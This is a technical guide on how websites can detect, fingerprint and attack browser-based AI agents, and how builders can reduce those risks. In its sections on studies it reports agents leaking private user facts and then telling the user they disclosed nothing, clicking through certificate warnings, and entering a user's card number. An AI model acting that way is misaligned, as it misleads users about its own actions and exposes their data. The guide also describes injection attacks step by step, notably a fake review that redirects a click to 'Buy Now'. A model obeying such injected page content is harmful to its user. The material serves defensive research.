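A model needs a way to specify which button to click, so the agent's software often gives each button, link and field a short label. AutoGen's browsing component combines these labels with the accessibility tree, according to Kang and colleagues.

Claude's extension also uses labels. The GitHub user sshh12 (2026) read its source code and described how it works in *Claude for Chrome Extension Internals (v1.0.56)*. The extension injects a function that goes through the page's structure and lists each element with its role, name and a label such as `ref_7`. It also keeps a map from each label to the real element, so it can find the right one when the model uses `ref_7`.

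Other changes are for the user. Perplexity's Comet browser adds a stop button while its assistant is working. Claude's extension draws an overlay and hides it before each screenshot and click, presumably to keep it out of the way. Filling in forms can also require injected code. Claude's extension can set a field's value directly and then send the events that the page expects after a change.

### The page's environment and an isolated one

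All the ordinary scripts on a page share one environment. They can read the same global variables through an object called `window`, and they use the same built-in functions. If an automation tool runs its helper code there, any other script on the page, including an advertiser's, can find it.

The site can also tamper with the helper. If the helper finds buttons with the built-in function `document.querySelectorAll`, the site can replace that function with a version that leaves out the "Cancel" button. The button will then be missing from the model's input.

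Chrome can also run code in an "isolated world", which has its own variables and its own copies of the built-in functions, so the site's scripts can't read or replace them. Extensions normally run their page scripts in an isolated world, and outside software can create one through CDP. Playwright's `evaluate` command, which many developers use, runs code in the page's own environment.

Isolation hides the agent's tools from the site, but isolated code shares the DOM with the page's own scripts, so the site can still detect any button, colour or label that code adds to the page.

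Builders can't tell from a variable's name whether page scripts can read it. According to sshh12, Claude's extension stores its element map in `window.__claudeElementMap`. Any page script could read that variable if it were in the page's environment, but not if it were in an isolated world, which has a separate `window`. The Chrome command that injects the code uses an isolated world by default. The extension also has a tool that runs model-written JavaScript in the page's own environment, where the site can see anything the code leaves behind.

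### The automation flag

The simplest trace is the `navigator.webdriver` property, which still reliably identified the common frameworks in 2026. Gundelach and colleagues report that it is `true` in every browser that Playwright controls, with or without a visible window. In their scan, 34% of sites read the property. Fayolle and colleagues recognised Selenium, Playwright and Puppeteer mainly by signals of this kind.

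A missing flag doesn't show that a person is in control. Castle, which sells bot detection, didn't find the flag in OpenAI's agent, Skyvern (a cloud service) or Browserbase (which rents out cloud browsers). Its tests probably date from mid-2025, since the browsers reported version 138. Whether the flag appears depends largely on how the software starts the browser, and an extension in the user's own Chrome doesn't normally set it.

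The flag reveals only that the browser is automated, which site operators can fairly expect to know. Builders should leave it unchanged, especially since overriding it can create a more distinctive trace.

### Variables and altered functions

A variable left by a framework can reveal which framework the agent uses. When Castle ran Playwright through Browserbase with basic stealth mode on, its test page found a global variable called `playwright__binding`, which identified the framework but not the company running the browser.

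Sites look for many such names. In Gundelach and colleagues' study, 28% of sites checked for traces of Selenium, and 32% checked for PhantomJS, an abandoned headless browser. Sites may therefore keep checking for a distinctive name long after the product stops using it.

A site can also check whether someone has altered the browser's built-in functions. If a script converts a genuine built-in function to text, it gets a short placeholder containing `[native code]`. A replacement function may return its own source code instead. Gundelach and colleagues replaced built-in functions to record what sites were checking, and they warn that a site could detect their recorder this way. Among agents, Crawl4AI has an `override_navigator` setting that changes built-in browser properties.

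An override may also miss part of the browser. The Browserbase session reported a Mac to scripts on the page but Linux to a web worker, a background script with its own environment. Castle noticed a similar mismatch in OpenAI's agent, but it mattered less because the agent identified itself with a signature.

### Added elements and styles

A site could detect Comet's assistant even though it left no global variables. Castle found that Comet includes an extension that doesn't appear in the browser's list of extensions. When the assistant took control, this extension added a "Stop Comet Assistant" button with a fixed ID to the page, and a page script could watch for that ID.

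Comet also changed the style of any element with the same ID. Castle put a blue element with that ID on a test page. It stayed blue in ordinary Chrome, but Comet changed its colour and position even when the assistant was idle. A site could therefore recognise people who used Comet for their own browsing.

These results also probably date from mid-2025, and a small update could have removed the traces since. Wang and colleagues identified Comet in 2026 by other traits, so their results don't show whether the button is still detectable.

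Some agents put their whole interface in the page. *GapLeak* (Cheong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives Agent-E as an example of an agent that appears as an overlay on the current page. Such an overlay may identify the product and also show the user's instructions. If it displays the instructions in ordinary page elements, the site's scripts can read them, and a shop could learn, for example, that the user is willing to pay up to $400. This is an inference from how web pages work, and nobody has demonstrated the attack on Agent-E.

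### Side effects of a debugger

Claude's extension attaches Chrome's debugger to a tab to use CDP, and detaches it when the task ends. Comet also sends its clicks through the debugger. An attached debugger doesn't have to add anything to the page, but it can change how the browser behaves.

One known test uses the browser's console, where scripts write messages for developers. If debugging software is receiving these messages, the browser may read the properties of each object a script writes there to prepare a preview. The site can write an object with a property that runs code when read. If that code runs, debugging software is probably receiving the messages.

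Castle reported a CDP leak in the Browserbase session but none in OpenAI's agent or Skyvern. About 21% of the sites in Gundelach and colleagues' study checked for traces of Chrome's developer tools. The console test is weak evidence of an agent because a programmer with the developer tools open can trigger it too. The result also depends on the browser version, so builders should run the test on the version they ship.

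Chrome normally displays a warning bar while an extension uses the debugger. The bar can shorten the page area, which a script may detect as a change in window size partway through the visit.

### Extension files and the LinkedIn dispute

A website can't get a list of installed extensions from Chrome, but it can test for them one at a time. An extension may allow pages to load some of its files, such as icons or style sheets. Each file's address normally contains the extension's ID, which is the same for everyone who installs it from Chrome's store. Techwalla's *LinkedIn Browser Extension Scanning Explained* gives the example of the writing assistant Grammarly, which makes some of its style sheets available to pages. If a site's request for one of them succeeds, the visitor has Grammarly installed.

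LinkedIn does this on a large scale. In spring 2026, the group Fairlinked published "BrowserGate", a report accusing the company of secretly searching visitors' browsers. The news site BleepingComputer ran its own test and confirmed that LinkedIn's script checked for 6,236 extensions, according to Tom's Hardware.

The list appears to have grown quickly, though the counts conflict. Security Affairs' *LINKEDIN BROWSERGATE* reports 5,459 extensions in December 2025 and 6,167 in February 2026, while Tom's Hardware mentions a separate count of about 3,000 that February.

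LinkedIn disputes the accusations about its motives, but not that it scans. Fairlinked suggested that the company was finding out which businesses use its competitors' sales tools. LinkedIn told reporters that it scans to catch people who break its terms of use, according to TechRadar. It also said that the report came from someone whose account it had restricted for violations including scraping, according to Biometric Update's *Et tu, browser?*

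The case shows that at least one major site probes for extensions, but not how many others do. LinkedIn would have an obvious reason to add an agent's extension to its list, because its terms forbid automated access.

Security Affairs describes a second LinkedIn system that searches the page itself for changes that extensions have made. An extension can't avoid this kind of scan just by withholding its files. If it adds a stop button or an unusual attribute to the page, that could be enough to reveal it.

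### How a page can mislead an agent

Predictable labels can let an attacker choose what the agent clicks. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, demonstrated this with a fake product review:

1. The attacker works out which label the agent will give the shop's "Buy Now" button. This is possible because the agent numbers elements in order.
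2. The attacker posts a review containing a line that looks like the agent's own description of a "Read More" button, but with the label of "Buy Now".
3. A user asks the agent to summarise the reviews. The model sees what looks like a "Read More" button and asks to click it.
4. The software looks up the label in its map and clicks "Buy Now".

The attack worked on Claude in Chrome, the open-source extension Nanobrowser, and Google's coding agent Antigravity, which can also browse. Claude in Chrome asked the user for permission first but didn't specify which element it was about to click. Google and Anthropic have acknowledged the researchers' reports, so newer versions may behave differently.

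ChatGPT Atlas resisted because it used random labels. Choi and colleagues then measured the effect of random labels on six models from late 2025, using 45 test cases based on Nanobrowser's page format:

| Labels | What the attacker knew | Attacks that succeeded, by model |
|---|---|---|
| Numbered in order | The label | 33–100% |
| Random | Nothing, or a wrong guess | 0% |
| Random | The correct label | 60–100% |

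Random labels did not reduce the models' accuracy on pages without an attack. Stripping brackets and similar characters from the page's text also blocked most attacks, but lowered accuracy from at least 97.8% to between 67% and 81%.

The last row of the table shows why labels should stay out of the DOM. If the software attaches random labels to the elements, any script on the page can read them, though someone who can only post a review can't run such a script.

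The site's owner has little need for this trick, because the owner can rename the "Buy Now" button directly. The agent's traces are more useful to the owner for learning what the agent is doing. For example, if the agent highlights a button before clicking it, the highlight reveals the click in advance, and if an overlay disappears just before each screenshot, a script may be able to tell when the agent is taking one.

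That timing could help with another attack. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) tested placing a transparent layer over a payment page between the agent's screenshot and its click. The agent reported that it had clicked "Place Order", but the layer had caught the click and sent the form to the attacker's address.

The attacker in that experiment could already run code in the user's session. A website could make the same change to its own page without that access, but it is an inference that the site could use the agent's overlay to time the change. Claude's extension checks that the tab is still on the same domain before it clicks or types, but this check wouldn't catch a change within the page.

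A site's script could also interfere with controls that the agent adds to the page, by covering a stop button or sending a click event to an approval button. Extensions can reject simulated clicks by checking the event's `isTrusted` property, but it's safer to keep approvals out of the page.

### Compare the page with and without the agent

Builders can find most of these traces by recording the same page in an ordinary browser and in the agent's browser. The test page should have a form, a few buttons and enough content to scroll, but no ads or other third-party scripts that could change between visits.

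1. Put the recording script in the page itself and make it the first script to run. A recorder that runs through an extension may be in an isolated world and miss what the site can see.
2. In an ordinary browser with no extensions, save the names of all global variables, the value of `navigator.webdriver` and the text of commonly altered built-in functions. Save the DOM and the elements' styles too.
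3. Repeat this with the agent installed but idle, and again while it does a task. Comet's style change was visible when the assistant was idle, but its button appeared only when the assistant was working.
4. During the task, record page changes as they happen with a `MutationObserver`, the browser's tool for reporting changes to the DOM. A copy saved at the end could miss an overlay that appeared for only a second.
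5. For an extension, have the page request every file that the extension makes available. Add dummy elements with the same IDs as the extension's own elements, to see whether their styles change.

A person should also do the task by hand, because opening a menu or filling in a form changes the page even without an agent. If a script or page change appears only in the agent's runs, the builder should search for it in the code of both the agent and its framework. One that comes from the framework may identify that framework on every site the agent visits.

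The test should include a page embedded from another domain. Some extensions run their scripts in every embedded frame, so an advertiser might detect an agent from inside an ad's frame without being able to read the main page.

### Change less of the page

The best remedy is to avoid changing the page where possible. The agent software can get the accessibility tree through CDP instead of injecting a function to build it. It can keep its labels in an isolated world or outside the browser, and draw highlights on a copy of the screenshot. Status messages and approval buttons can go in the browser's side panel, where page scripts can't reach them. Claude's extension already keeps its conversation there.

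Any helper code that the agent needs in the page should run in an isolated world. If the agent needs a visible element, the builder can put the contents in a closed shadow root, a part of the page that ordinary scripts can't read. Scripts can still detect the container, so it shouldn't have a distinctive name or change the style of the site's own elements.

Labels should be random and change each time the software reads the page. Just before a click, isolated code should also check that the element at the chosen point is still the one the model selected. This would have caught the transparent layer in the payment experiment, which a second screenshot would have missed because the page looked the same. Any request for approval should identify the button by the text of the element the software is about to click.

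An extension should make files available to pages only if it has to. If it does, the developer can limit them to particular sites and turn on `use_dynamic_url`, a Chrome setting that replaces the fixed ID in their addresses with one that changes each session. The setting doesn't help if the extension inserts such an address into the page, because the site can read it there.

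## Check what clicks, typing and timing reveal about the framework and the model

An agent that leaves the page unchanged still has to click, type and scroll, and any script on the page can record those actions. A site may use the record to work out whether the visitor is an agent, which framework or product it uses, and which language model controls it. There is much stronger evidence that a site can recognise an agent or its framework than that it can identify the model.

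### How typing exposes the input method

When a person types a letter into a form, the browser fires a `keydown` event, an `input` event when the text changes, and a `keyup` event when the person releases the key. It fires a `change` event when the person leaves the field. Pasting normally produces a `paste` event and one `input` event for the whole text. An agent's software can type, paste, or set the field's value from a script, and each method produces a different set of events.

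The framework's defaults often determine the typing pattern a website sees. According to Playwright's *Forms*, its typing tool for agents enters the whole text at once unless the caller asks for slow typing. Playwright also has a keyboard command that fires events for every character, but the default delay between key presses is 0 ms.

Wang and colleagues measured how both their seven agents and people entered text. The times below are averages, and the gap is the time between releasing one key and pressing the next.

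| Visitor | How the text arrives | Key held down | Gap before the next key |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Mostly keystrokes | 97.5 ms | 120.4 ms |
| Manus | Keystrokes | 52.9 ms | 1.4 ms |
| Skyvern | A block of text, then keystrokes | 11.3 ms | 9.5 ms |
| Browser Use | Keystrokes | 10.2 ms | 5.3 ms |
| Claude's extension | Sets the value directly; keystrokes if told to type | 0.9 ms | 0.6 ms |
| ChatGPT Agent | Pastes with Ctrl+V | 66.6 ms, shortcut only | – |
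| Comet | Fires a paste event, after Ctrl+A on Windows | 3.0 ms, shortcut only | – |
| Atlas | Fires a paste event | – | – |

At these speeds, a person takes about 11 seconds to type 50 characters, and Browser Use takes less than one second. The gaps between people's keystrokes also varied much more, with a standard deviation of 79 ms, compared with less than 1 ms for every agent that typed. People often pressed one key before releasing the previous one.

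Skyvern's source code explains its mixed pattern. If a text is longer than 20 characters, Skyvern inserts all but the last 20 in one block, then types those 20 with a programmed delay of 10 ms. A 35-character address would appear as a block of 15 characters followed by 20 keystrokes. In the forum task, which asked for a long reply in a single box, nearly all the text arrived in the block. Skyvern may type the ending so that the page can react to it. Its documentation page on *type* recommends typing character by character in fields with search suggestions or one-time passcodes.

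Browser Use's recorded times, by contrast, differ from its code, which sets a gap of 18 ms and holds each key for 1 ms.

Some agents also filled in fields in distinctive ways. Browser Use clears each field before typing, which fires an extra `input` and `change` event, so it produced about twice as many `change` events as the other agents when booking a flight. Manus pressed Delete before it started typing. ChatGPT Agent pasted with Ctrl+V even in runs that reported a Mac. Macs normally paste with Cmd+V, so those runs probably used Linux, as the agent's odd font list also suggested.

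Skyvern sometimes typed an answer, deleted all of it and typed another with the same meaning. Wang and colleagues suspect it was trying several versions written by the model. A page script can read every draft, so this behavior could reveal not only the framework but also details that the final version leaves out.

### Pointers that jump and pages that scroll in steps

None of Wang and colleagues' agents moved the pointer across the page. For each click, the site recorded one `mousemove` event at the target, followed immediately by a button press and release. People produced a continuous stream of positions, which let the researchers calculate how much the path curved. The range of that curvature was the combined classifier's second most useful behavioural feature, after the presence of a paste event.

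Kang and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. On their pages with an input box and a button, the Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT agents had pointer paths more than 150 pixels long. But the paper gives no formula for path length, so the measure may include jumps. If an agent clicks in the box and then on a button 150 pixels away, the distance between recorded positions is 150 pixels, even if the site recorded no positions in between.

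The other results fit this explanation. AutoGen and Skyvern had very short pointer paths and almost no `keydown` events on those pages. An agent that fills the box without clicking in it leaves only one pointer position, at the button, so its path has almost no length. The question remains open, though, because the papers tested different Claude and ChatGPT products, and perhaps different versions of Browser Use and Skyvern. Builders can check their own agent by counting the pointer positions between two clicks in the event log.

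The studies also differ on how Skyvern types. The version that Wang and colleagues tested would have used keystrokes for at least the last 20 characters of an email address, but Kang and colleagues saw Skyvern submit text without any keystrokes. A change of version or input command would explain the difference.

Scrolling depends partly on how the agent reads the page. Skyvern and Manus mostly jumped to the target element in no measurable time, and often stopped at the same positions across runs. Skyvern jumps because Playwright scrolls an element into view before acting on it. Atlas, Comet, Claude's extension and ChatGPT Agent scrolled down in separate bursts, possibly because they took a new screenshot after each step. Browser Use did both. Most agents scrolled less than people, but ChatGPT Agent scrolled further and for longer.

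A page can also test how an agent reads it. Kang and colleagues hid a button until the pointer passed over its panel, and only AutoGen and Browser Use clicked it. Both agents read the page's structure, where they could have found the button before it became visible.

The pauses between actions also differed. AutoGen paused longest, which the researchers attribute to its calling the model before every action. ChatGPT waited for long periods and then acted in quick bursts. Using only the timing of page requests, their classifier correctly identified 86% of visitors, but it recognised people poorly (an F1 score of 0.54). An agent's timing may differ on another website or with a harder task.

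### Why an unfamiliar task lowers the score

Wang and colleagues' behavioural classifier used 50 measurements and XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees. Its F1 of 0.999 fell when one task was missing from its training, and the size of the fall depended on the task:

| Task missing from training | Behaviour alone | Behaviour and browser attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Flight booking | 0.63 | 0.97 |
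| Keyboard shopping | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| Forum reply | 0.80 | 0.93 |

Flight booking was probably hardest because it had many short fields, menus and a date picker. The shopping task needed one search and the forum task one long reply, so a classifier trained on those two had no examples of an agent filling in a long form. A count of `change` events that identifies Browser Use on one page can be normal on another.

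Claude's extension is the clearest example of the problem. Only the forum task included an instruction to type, so a classifier trained on the other two tasks had no examples of the extension's keystrokes.

Adding browser attributes restored most of the lost accuracy, because those attributes don't change with the task. But the agents ran on the same computers for all three tasks, so the combined scores partly measure whether the classifier could recognise the researchers' machines. The scores would probably be lower for local agents running on customers' own computers. They are more realistic for cloud agents, whose customers all use the provider's machines.

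A shop that wants to recognise agents only on its own checkout page avoids most of this difficulty, because it can train on visits to that page.

### How well actions identify the model

Lugoloobi and colleagues tested 14 models with the same framework, Midscene.js, a library that sends screenshots to the model and turns its decisions into Playwright commands. They ran nine models on their own hardware and five through online services, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

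Each model attempted 1,050 tasks once. The paper's four web environments are two sets of questions to answer on Wikipedia and two sets of products to find on Amazon, all on the live sites. A script recorded clicks, key presses, scrolling and page changes, and when each happened, without altering the page or testing the model. The researchers reduced each visit to 41 measurements and trained an XGBoost classifier on them.

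The paper's headline figure, an F1 of up to 96%, is for one model, Seed-2.0-Lite, on one set of Wikipedia questions. The average F1 across all 14 models was 79% and 75% on the two Wikipedia sets, and 74% and 73% on the Amazon sets. Guessing would give about 7%. GPT-5.4 scored between 68% and 92%, and Claude Opus 4.6 between 66% and 75%. A model's accuracy on the questions had almost no relation to how easily the classifier recognised it.

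The most useful clues were about timing, especially how much the pauses varied, the average time between clicks and the wait before the first action. These times depend on the computer that runs the model as well as on the model itself, so the classifier could have been recognising the server. To check, the researchers ran three open-weight models under two serving programs. A classifier trained on data from one program and tested on data from the other had an F1 of 83 to 84%. Without timing information, it still reached 70 to 73%, compared with 33% for guessing. The researchers didn't vary the type of processor or the server's location, so a model could still look different when another company hosts it.

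A site wouldn't need much data. Fewer than a third of the training visits, or about 50 per model for three of the four task sets, were enough to get nearly the best result. Collecting all the visits took about three days and cost $2,890 in model fees.

Recognition within a single visit improves as the site records more events. The average F1 was 27% after 10 events, 56% after 50 and 72% after 100, compared with 75% for whole visits. Every key press counts as an event, so typing one search phrase may produce 20 or 30. An agent that opens one page, reads it and leaves gives the site very little data for recognizing it.

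The classifier did badly in settings it hadn't seen:

| Trained on | Tested on | Average F1 | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task set | The same task set | 73–79% | 7% |
| Both task sets on a site | Either of them | 71–81% | 7% |
| One task set | The other set on the same site | 41–56% | 7% |
| One site | The other site | 26–30% | 7% |
| One framework | The same framework | 80–83% | 17% |
| One framework | The other framework | 10–21% | 17% |
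| Both frameworks | Either of them | 74–81% | 17% |

The framework tests used six models and compared Midscene.js with Browser Use, which gives the model the page's HTML as well as screenshots. A classifier trained on one framework did no better than guessing on the other. The classifier therefore recognises a model working through a particular framework on a particular kind of task. A website can't rely on a ready-made detector for Claude or GPT, but it can run common combinations of model and framework on its own pages and train a classifier on the results.

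Lugoloobi and colleagues also tried two ways to hide the model. One added random delays between actions. This sharply reduced the score of a classifier trained on ordinary visits, but retraining it on delayed visits restored most of its accuracy. The retrained classifier relied more on where the agent clicked and how often it followed links or pressed keys such as Enter and Tab.

The other method gave every model the same browsing procedure, such as making one short search and checking the results in order. With four models on Browser Use, this cut the classifier's F1 from 92% to 44%, but retraining raised it to 96%. Both methods could help against a site that never updates its classifier, but they offer little protection against one that does. Changing the procedure often would only force the site to collect new samples.

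### How strong each conclusion is

| What the site concludes | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The visitor is an agent | Strong for the agents tested: their typing and pointer events differ greatly from people's | The studies include few people, and some people leave similar traces |
| It uses a particular framework or product | Strong if the site has examples from the same pages | Accuracy falls on a new task, and an update can change the pattern |
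| A particular model drives it | Moderate: 73–79% on average among 14 known models | The site needs a long visit and examples from the same framework and site |

A lack of keystrokes or pointer movement doesn't prove that a visitor is an agent. Password managers fill in fields without typing, and a finger on a touchscreen doesn't move a pointer between taps. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Kang and colleagues report testing people who browse with a screen reader or voice control. A keystroke that lasts less than a millisecond is much better evidence of an agent than a pasted address.

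The framework result is convincing because a rule in Skyvern's code determines how it enters the last 20 characters, whatever text the model writes. The result is also fragile, because a developer can change that rule in an afternoon.

To identify the model, a site first has to know that the visitor is an agent and which framework it uses. Lugoloobi and colleagues assume that the site already knows the visitor is an agent, and their data contain no human visits. If the site gets the framework wrong, its guess about the model may be useless. The experiment is evidence that attacks aimed at a known model are a risk, but mainly on sites where agents stay long enough to search, compare options and fill in forms.

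### What a choice can reveal about the user

An agent's clicks can also reveal private facts about its user, and the site can read them without a classifier. *AGENTTELL* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, using Browser Use on two websites in one session. On the first site, the agent learned a private fact, such as the user's membership in a trade union. On the second, it could register for an event through that union or choose a general option that worked equally well. The user had told the agent not to share personal details with any website, yet it chose the option that matched the private fact in 61.1% of the 7,630 sessions in which it held one. When agents held a different fact, they chose a given option in only 1.2% of sessions, so a general preference for certain options can't explain the result. In 34.5% of the sessions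 with a leak, the agent told the user it had disclosed nothing. The websites were simple and fictional, and each offered an option to match every possible secret, so the 61.1% isn't an estimate of how often agents leak facts in ordinary browsing.

### What builders can change

The first step is to find out where each trait comes from, again by changing one part at a time, first the model and then the framework or input command. Traits that come from the framework are usually easy to change, unlike those that come from the model.

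Builders should choose the input method that suits the page. Real key events suit fields that react to each character, while inserting the whole text at once is quicker and often sufficient elsewhere. The software should use the right keyboard shortcuts for the operating system it runs on, and wait for the model's final text before entering anything, so that the site never receives rejected drafts. These changes prevent mistakes and unnecessary disclosure, but a site may still recognise the agent.

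Waiting for the page to respond helps an agent avoid missing a confirmation or submitting a form twice. Adding random delays, however, is a poor way to hide which model the agent uses. Delays of up to five seconds, averaging 2.5, would add 100 seconds to a task with 40 actions, and a site that retrained its classifier would recover most of its accuracy.

**Separating contexts** is the most useful change for the user's privacy. A builder can start each unrelated task with an empty context and pass on only the facts it needs. In tests by Shahriar and colleagues, it mattered whether the agent had written the private fact into its memory before reaching the second site. The agent did this in 93% of sessions when the first task required the fact, and in 26% when it didn't. Once the fact was in memory, the agent leaked it more than 80% of the time in both cases.

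Telling the model to be discreet is less reliable. *SPILLAGE* (Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) tested shopping agents on Amazon and eBay after giving them a mix of relevant and irrelevant personal details. In a small test with 13 invented customers, an instruction not to use irrelevant information raised the rate of oversharing from 58.9% to 86.0%. Removing the irrelevant details beforehand worked better. With Browser Use, this raised the share of completed tasks in five of six settings, by up to 17.9 percentage points, and lowered it slightly in the sixth. The study used older OpenAI models, but the newer models in the trade-union experiment also leaked facts despite an instruction.

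A filter on typed text would miss many of these disclosures. On Amazon, Roh and colleagues counted 905 cases in which Browser Use with GPT-4o directly revealed an irrelevant detail through a click or similar action, and 182 in which it typed one. On eBay, the same agent revealed more by typing (58 cases) than through clicks and similar actions (28), so builders need to check both.

For sensitive tasks, the software can check a link or option before the agent selects it. If the choice would reveal something about the user and a more general option would work as well, the software can select the general one or ask the user. Reports of what the agent disclosed should be based on the log of its actions, because the model's own account is often wrong.

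The model still decides which results to open, where to click and when it has seen enough. Changing the model or restricting its choices produces a different pattern, which a site can also learn. A builder should assume that a determined site can identify the model, and should test prompt injections against the same combination of model and framework that customers use. When a service lets customers choose among many models, fewer customers share each one, and a site might use a rare choice to help link one customer's visits.

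## Close the routes from a web page into the machine behind the browser

A malicious website may be able to attack the computer that runs an agent's browser by exploiting an unpatched flaw in the browser or something the builder has left within the browser's reach.

### Why an old version is a risk

A site can read the browser's version from its request headers. When Google fixes a security flaw in Chrome, it announces which version contains the fix, and public databases list the flaw under a CVE number. The site can use these records to look up which known flaws the browser still has. Chromium's source code is also public, so attackers can study a fix to work out how to attack browsers that don't have it yet.

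Director, Browserbase's own cloud agent, is the clearest example. On 19 September 2025, Ukani and colleagues found it running Chromium 124, which was 16 major versions behind and has 340 known flaws. By 13 November, it was running a current version.

Most of those flaws wouldn't give an attacker control of the machine on their own. Chrome runs each page's code in a sandbox, a restricted process with little access to the rest of the computer, so an attacker normally needs one flaw to take over that process and another to escape it. A list of 340 flaws makes it much easier to find both.

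Code editors with built-in browsers have had the same problem. *Cursor, Windsurf IDEs riddled with 94+ n-day Chromium vulnerabilities* (Orman, 2025) reported at least 94 known Chromium flaws in two AI code editors. The researchers used one of the flaws to cause a crash, according to BeyondMachines' *Security researchers report critical security flaws in Cursor and Windsurf IDEs*. Both editors are based on VS Code, which is built on Electron, a framework with its own copy of Chromium. A fix from Google has to pass through Electron and VS Code before it reaches Cursor's users.

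Agent frameworks can also delay browser updates. Each Playwright release comes with a particular browser build, so a builder who stays on an old Playwright may also stay on an old browser. *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, a January 2026 report from the security company Trail of Bits, notes that many browsers with built-in agents are weeks or months behind on patches. It warns that an attacker could combine a prompt injection with a browser flaw to take over the whole browser.

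### Measure the delay in days

The most useful measure is the number of days since a newer release replaced the agent's version. Chrome 125 replaced Chrome 124 in May 2024, so Director's browser had been out of date for about 16 months. Counting major versions is less precise because Google also releases security fixes between them.

The builder therefore needs the full version number. Chrome's User-Agent normally gives only the major version, but the test site can request the full number through client hints. Because software can override these headers, the builder should also read the version from the browser program itself, then compare that number with Google's list of releases.

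Firefox has a long-support edition, ESR, which receives security fixes for about a year without changing its main version number. The container that Anthropic supplied for Claude Computer Use included Firefox 128.10.1 ESR, which Mozilla released in May 2025. That version probably lacked some fixes by that autumn, although the study counted only Director's browser as outdated.

These checks should use live sessions. Chrome doesn't switch to a new version until it restarts, so a cloud browser that has been open for weeks can be running an older version than the one installed on its host.

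### Problems in eight agents

In 2025, Ukani and colleagues tested eight agents with 15 measurements. They counted a problem only if a person wouldn't face it when using the agent's underlying browser directly. They compared agents built on Chromium with ordinary Chrome. They found 30 problems, with at least two in every agent.

Seven of the 30 consisted only of the agent having to send pages to a model on someone else's servers. The table's last column excludes these seven.

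| Agent | All problems | Problems other than the remote model |
|---|---|---|
| Director | 7 | Outdated browser; no phishing or certificate warnings; a saved profile that users couldn't delete; personal data given to sites |
| Browser Use | 5 | No warnings for phishing or revoked certificates; weaker tracking protection; accepted cookies and notifications |
| ChatGPT Agent | 4 | No phishing warnings; accepted cookies; sent a ZIP code |
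| Claude Computer Use | 4 | Accepted cookies; gave personal data to sites |
| Amazon Nova Act | 4 | No phishing warnings; weaker tracking protection; accepted cookies |
| Claude for Chrome | 2 | Gave age and ZIP code to a site that required them |
| Comet | 2 | No phishing warnings |
| Google Project Mariner | 2 | No phishing warnings |

**Warnings.** Chrome normally shows a full-page warning before it opens a site on Google's list of dangerous sites. Six of the eight agents showed no warning for a harmless test page on that list. The other two, both from Anthropic, inherited the warnings of the browsers they ran in. Without this warning, an agent that manages email could follow a phishing link and ask its user to log in to a fake bank site.

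A browser uses a site's certificate to check that it has reached the right site. Director loaded sites with expired, self-signed and revoked certificates without a warning. Browser Use showed a warning for a self-signed certificate, but the model, Claude Sonnet, clicked through it to finish its task. Accepting an invalid certificate is especially dangerous behind a residential proxy, because a dishonest proxy operator could impersonate the site and read the user's password. Chrome's `SSLErrorOverrideAllowed` policy can remove the option to continue, so the model can't click through the warning.

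**Tracking protection.** Chrome gives an advertiser's script separate storage on each website that includes it, which makes it harder for the advertiser to save an ID on one site and read it on another. By default, this separation doesn't cover cookies. Nova Act and Browser Use lacked part of this protection. Browser Use lacked it even when it ran the user's installed Chrome, so the cause was probably a launch setting. Playwright, which Nova Act uses, has turned this protection off at launch.

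Two of Browser Use's other problems came from attempts to avoid interruptions or detection. Its Chromium version included an extension that dismisses cookie banners by accepting the cookies. It also granted every request to send notifications, which was meant to avoid fingerprinting, according to a comment in its source code.

The researchers invented a user called Sarah and asked each agent to find the cheapest shoes on a test site. One page offered a discount for personal details, and another hid the price until the agent entered them. If Sarah had mentioned her details earlier in the conversation, Director and Claude Computer Use gave both pages her email address, ZIP code, password, age, gender, sexual orientation and race. Director also entered her credit card number. Claude Computer Use wrote that it would enter the number too, but a safety override stopped it. In one run, ChatGPT Agent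 estimated the user's ZIP code from an IP address and sent it to a page that required one. Most of the other agents entered made-up values or reported that they couldn't get the price.

Ukani and colleagues reported 13 problems to the vendors in October and November 2025. The responses varied:

- Perplexity fixed Comet's missing phishing warnings by 2 December.
- Amazon paid a bounty and was still investigating. Google gave the report its second-highest priority.
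- Anthropic asked for more information about all three reports it received.
- OpenAI dismissed its one report. All four about Director were dismissed too, although Director's browser was up to date by mid-November.
- Browser Use didn't reply to either of its two.

Builders can still use public test pages to check certificates at badssl.com, phishing warnings on Google's pages, and separated storage on DuckDuckGo's.

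### What a badly isolated browser can reach

A browser can reach most of what its machine can reach unless something blocks it. Page scripts can try to use that access, and so can the agent if text on the page leads it to open an internal address. Browser rules restrict scripts much more than they restrict the agent, because the browser treats an address from the automation layer much like one a user typed.

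**Local services** are programs that accept connections from the same machine or network, such as a database's control panel. Many don't ask for a password because their developers expected only local visitors. Infosecurity Magazine's *Flaws in Popular IDE Extensions Allow Data Exfiltration* describes a flaw in Live Server, a VS Code extension with over 72 million downloads that runs a web server for previewing pages. If a developer opened a malicious link while Live Server was running, the attacker could copy files from the machine. The main defense is a firewall rule that stops the browser from connecting to private addresses. Since version 142, Chrome has asked for permission before a public site's script contacts the local network, but this doesn't stop an agent from opening a local address itself.

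**An open debugging port** gives full control of the browser, including its cookies and tabs. *When your user is an AI agent*, a post by a member of the Chrome DevTools team, explains that the Chrome DevTools Protocol (CDP) has no authentication, so any program on the machine can connect to the port. Recent versions of Chrome reject direct connections from web pages, but an agent that can run commands could still connect. Builders can avoid opening a port by using a private pipe between the automation layer and the browser, which is Playwright's default for Chromium. If they need a port, it should accept connections only from the same machine. Since version 136, Chrome has refused to open the port on a user's default profile, which protects personal logins but not the logins in an agent's own profile.

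**Cloud credential services** supply temporary keys to programs on a rented machine, usually at the internal address 169.254.169.254. Someone who obtained the keys through the browser might be able to open the builder's databases. Builders should block the browser's access to that address and, on Amazon's cloud, require IMDSv2, a version of the service that an ordinary page load can't use. Giving the browser's machine no cloud permissions is safer still, because it leaves no keys to steal.

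**Local files** have addresses that begin with `file://`. If a user clicks such a link on an ordinary website in Chrome or Edge, nothing happens, according to text/plain's *Restrictions on File Urls* (2019). But the automation layer may be able to open the same address directly. Chrome's `URLBlocklist` policy can block all `file://` addresses, and running the browser in a container without private files limits the damage if the block fails.

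### Browsers built into coding assistants

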